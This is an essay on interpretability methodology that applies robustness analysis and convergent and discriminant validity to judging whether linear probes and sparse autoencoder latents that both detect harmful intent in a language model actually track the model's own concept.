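In philosophy of science, robustness analysis means checking whether a result holds under several different methods. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that every model of an ecosystem simplifies something, but a result shared by models with different simplifications probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the argument to detecting things. We can trust that a table is there if we can see and touch it, because sight and touch go wrong in different ways. Wimsatt also warned that agreement is misleading when the methods are less independent than they seem.

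In a critique of Levins's paper, Orzack and Sober (1993) argued that agreement between models proves little by itself. If we know that one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. But if all of them could be false, the shared result may follow from a false assumption they have in common.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a second method helps if it can rule out a rival explanation of the first method's result, even if the two methods aren't independent in every respect. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. The particles might have been alive, but Brown ruled this out when he saw the same movement in particles of glass and rock. Repeating the experiment with pollen from another plant would not have tested that explanation.

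When a linear probe appears to detect harmful intent, it may instead have combined thousands of faint patterns that happen to fit the labels. A matching latent is evidence against this, because SAE training fixed the available directions before the analyst looked at any labels. The labels may also correlate with another property, such as the format of the prompt. Agreement doesn't count against that explanation, since a latent for the format would match the probe just as well. In Anthropic's bioweapons study, for example, the SAE classifier and the linear probe both learned academic formatting as a cue.

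The activations may also carry information about harmful intent that the model never uses. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Someone who looks at them, weighs them and picks them up will conclude each time that they are the same, and only a magnet will reveal the difference. A probe's success and a latent's match are both correlations between activations and labels, so neither can show whether the model uses the information.

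### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which they can't observe directly. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use other methods. It has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of different traits. Without discriminant validity, two tests of anxiety might agree only because both measure general unhappiness.

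The same design works for probes and latents. Suppose a probe and a latent for harmful intent correlate at 0.60 across a set of prompts, but the probe also correlates at 0.58 with a latent for violent topics, which fires on history essays and crime novels too. The first correlation then gives almost no reason to think that the probe detects harmful intent rather than violence. If the harmful-intent probe correlates at 0.75 with a probe for violent topics, the choice of method affects the scores more than the choice of concept does, which Campbell and Fiske treated as a warning sign.

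*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) defines comparable measures for SAEs and linear probes. It measures how well a method identifies a set of concepts by averaging each concept's strongest correlation with any single unit. A separate score is close to 1 if a concept correlates strongly with only one unit and close to 0 if it correlates with many. A study of harmful intent alone can't show discriminant validity, because it has no other concept to compare with.

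Campbell and Fiske also distinguished validity from reliability. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that the measurement is reliable, just as two thermometers of the same make may give the same wrong reading. Agreement is stronger evidence of validity when the methods differ more.

### What the two methods share

A probe and a latent usually read the same activations from the same layer of the same model. Both start by taking a dot product with one direction, so both may miss a concept that no single direction captures. The analyst usually picks the latent by how well it fits the labels used to train the probe.

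Two methods that use the same activations can agree with each other and still fail to match an outside standard. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used human ratings of how typical each member of a category is, such as a robin or a penguin among birds. They ranked the members by how many active latents each shared with the category's name, and separately by the cosine similarity of the activations. In the small model Gemma 3 270M, the latent ranking had almost no correlation with the human ratings in most categories, but was closer to the activation ranking. Someone who compared only the two rankings might think each confirmed the other as a measure of typicality. Their agreement is better evidence that the latents preserve some of the structure of the activations, which is what SAE training aims for.

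Picking the latent by its fit to the labels also makes a match more likely. Suppose an analyst tests 131,072 latents on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and the latents' scores are random. Most of the AUROCs would lie within 0.06 of 0.5, but the best would be about 0.75. With 500 prompts of each kind, the best would be about 0.58. Real latents score zero on most prompts, so chance raises their best AUROC by less, but a match on a small dataset still needs checking on new prompts.

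Some benchmarks increase the dependence between latents and probes. SAEBench's absorption measure treats a linear probe as the standard, so an SAE gets a better score if its main latents agree with the probe. If a developer uses this score to choose between SAEs, a later match between the chosen SAE and a probe is less surprising and therefore weaker evidence.

### How much a match should count

Accurate classifiers agree on most cases whether or not they detect the same thing. Suppose a probe and a latent are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of prompts, and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 82% of prompts. The probe would agree just as often with any other classifier that is 90% accurate and makes independent errors, including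 one that never uses the model's activations.

If both methods are wrong on a share s of the prompts, then

agreement = 0.8 + 2s

so once we know the two accuracies, the only new information is in the shared errors. An agreement rate of 90% means that s is 5%. Half of each method's errors are then shared, compared with the tenth that we would expect by chance. For two classifiers that are each 99% accurate, independent errors already give an agreement rate of 98%.

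A probe and a latent may make the same errors because some labels are wrong, some prompts are hard for any classifier, or both methods rely on the same spurious cue. These shared errors support a claim about the model only if they occur where the model's own concept differs from the analyst's.

Bayes' theorem shows how much shared flaws weaken a match. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that the model represents a concept, in the sense that it uses the information and doesn't merely carry it. The other figures here are also only illustrative. A probe succeeds with probability 0.95 if the model represents the concept and 0.6 if it doesn't, because unused information is often readable. A latent matches with probability 0.5 if the model represents the concept, because SAEs miss many concepts, and 0.2 if it doesn't. If neither result affects the chance of the other in either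 case, a success and a match together give odds of

(0.95 / 0.6) × (0.5 / 0.2) = 3.96

to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. The probe's success alone would have given 0.61.

Now suppose that the two methods share flaws. If the probe succeeded because of a spurious cue, there may well be a latent for the same cue, so the probability of a match without representation rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The odds fall to 1.98 to 1 and the probability of representation to 0.66. The match then adds only 5 percentage points to the probability based on the probe alone, instead of 19, and it would add nothing if the probability of a match without representation were 0.5.

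Shared flaws also make a failed match less informative. If the probe succeeds and no latent matches, the probability falls from 0.61 to 0.50 when the methods are independent, but only to 0.57 when they share flaws.

### Matches in random dictionaries

The crucial figure in this calculation is how often a latent would match even if the SAE had not found the model's concept. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues provide relevant evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or kept close to, their random starting values:

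- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random, and the SAE learns only when each latent should fire.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads along a random direction, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table compares these with a fully trained SAE that has 73,728 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All four are BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents per batch of tokens rather than per token. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

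| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, 1 latent | Probe accuracy, 5 latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

With random dictionary directions, the best single latent was 69% accurate, compared with 72% for the fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing. The accuracy of automatic descriptions was 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE's latents and 0.90 for the trained SAE's.

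Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the size of the dictionary, which has so many latents that some will correlate with any concept by chance. Testing on new prompts can't detect these chance correlations, because a random direction that happens to lie close to the concept's direction will separate new prompts too.

If activations vary equally in all of the model's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the concept's direction. But if most of the relevant variation lies in 20 dimensions, the best of the same number of random directions within them would have a cosine of about 0.78. The frozen decoder in the table had a similar advantage, because the researchers drew its random directions to follow the spread of real activations.

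Training an SAE still had some benefit in these results. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the closest baseline varied by measure. At layer 19 the gap in single-latent accuracy was wider, at 0.81 against 0.76 for BatchTopK and 0.81 against 0.74 for JumpReLU. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 such comparisons.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is within the range of the best matches Henry found between latents and concept directions, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder's latents have almost no chance of coming very close to a given feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows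 a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a perpendicular feature. The SAE kept most of its performance under this limit, with the editing score falling from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64.

If a probe succeeds, the concept is already known to be decodable, and a large random dictionary will often contain a latent that decodes it fairly well. A matching latent therefore adds to the probe's result only if it is clearly better than the best match in a random dictionary, such as those of the frozen SAEs.

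Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs find features that are known in advance. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

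When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although the task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The features in this test were independent, unlike those in a real model, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where partly frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with a fully trained one.

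### Latents that change between runs

Whether a latent matches a probe can also depend on the SAE's random starting weights. A logistic regression probe with a penalty on large weights has one best solution for a given dataset, so training it twice gives the same direction, while SAE training can end at many different solutions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to a partner in the other so that the overall similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

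Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions, so a latent can be easy to interpret even if it appears in only one training run.

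Latents that recur across training runs aren't necessarily correct. TopK SAEs were less consistent between runs than ReLU SAEs, but they were the best at recovering known features in artificial data. An SAE design could also learn the same wrong directions in every run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average may be higher partly because they used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions.

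Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. If this holds in larger models, a latent for a broad concept like harmful intent is more likely to be reproducible than the average latent.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in similar subspaces, so the SAEs may be dividing the same region in different ways. This would have little effect on a probe that uses many latents, but it would undermine a claim that any single latent is the model's concept. The agreement is loose, though, because the shared subspace has about 60% of the effective dimension of the whole activation space.

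A good probe score doesn't show that a latent is reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Single-latent probes did about equally well at every training size. But for BatchTopK SAEs, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token run met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match with the largest run, rising to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

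These figures may even be too high for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs from Ghosh and colleagues, the matching latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose report a similar problem with Gemma Scope. DeepMind told them that every SAE in the collection used the same random seed, so similar latents at neighbouring layers are not independent confirmation of each other.

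### Neurons as a third method

In late 2026 several researchers returned to studying the model's own neurons. Cammarata argues that most neurons have one main function, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sparse and predictable enough to study directly. Neurons are useful as a third method because they are part of the model and don't depend on SAE training or its random seed. If a neuron matches both the probe and the latent, the latent is less likely to be an artefact of how the SAE was built.

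Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons without labels, by looking at what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with these neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. As with latents, neurons with lower detection scores could still influence the model's behaviour.

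However, a concept may not have its own neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that one model kept most of its performance with only about 8% of the neurons in its selected blocks active on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The absence of a matching neuron, like the absence of a matching latent, is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

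### A stricter test

Agreement between a probe and a latent is better evidence if the analyst designs the comparison to rule out specific rival explanations. For harmful intent, the analyst could start by training the probe on prompts from some sources, selecting the latent on prompts from others, and testing both on a third group. The probe and the latent would then share fewer accidental cues, and luck in choosing among thousands of latents would no longer inflate the score.

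The analyst then repeats the search for a latent in random dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for image models. It subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary gives better matches even with random weights. Untrained SAEs take almost no compute to make, so an analyst can use many of them. The chance that the real latent beats the best latent in each of 19 random dictionaries by luck is 1 in 20. The partly frozen SAEs are a harder test but need training, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE.

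Training several SAEs with different random seeds shows whether the latent is reproducible. Retraining the probe on the same prompts would give the same result, so the analyst has to vary the training prompts instead.

The analyst can next compare the errors that the probe and the latent make. If each is 90% accurate on 1,000 prompts, we would expect about 10 shared errors by chance, so 30 would be a clear excess. To check whether those prompts are simply hard or mislabelled, the analyst can add a classifier that reads only the text, not the model's activations. Errors that the probe and the latent share with each other but not with this classifier are more likely to come from the model. These shared errors support the claim that both methods track the model's concept if the model also behaves as though it had made the same mistake, for instance by answering a harmful request that both methods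 rated harmless.

Pairs of inputs that differ in only one property test whether the methods respond to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was solid or striped, and checked whether the matching latents changed as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test. For harmful intent, the pairs could be requests with the same topic, length and format but different purposes.

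The last step is to intervene on the activations, because none of these checks shows that the model uses the information. The analyst changes the activations by the same amount along the pattern recovered from the probe, the latent's decoder direction and random directions. Suppose that an intervention has the predicted effect with probability 0.7 if the model represents the concept and 0.2 if it doesn't, where the 0.2 allows for effects through dormant pathways. A success would then raise the probability that the model represents the concept from 0.66 to 0.87, an increase of 21 points, compared with 5 from the match.

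The two interventions should also affect the same cases. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing a truth probe's direction and removing the latents that contributed most to its score changed almost the same number of answers. Similar totals could come from different sets of answers, so a stricter comparison would count the answers that changed under both.
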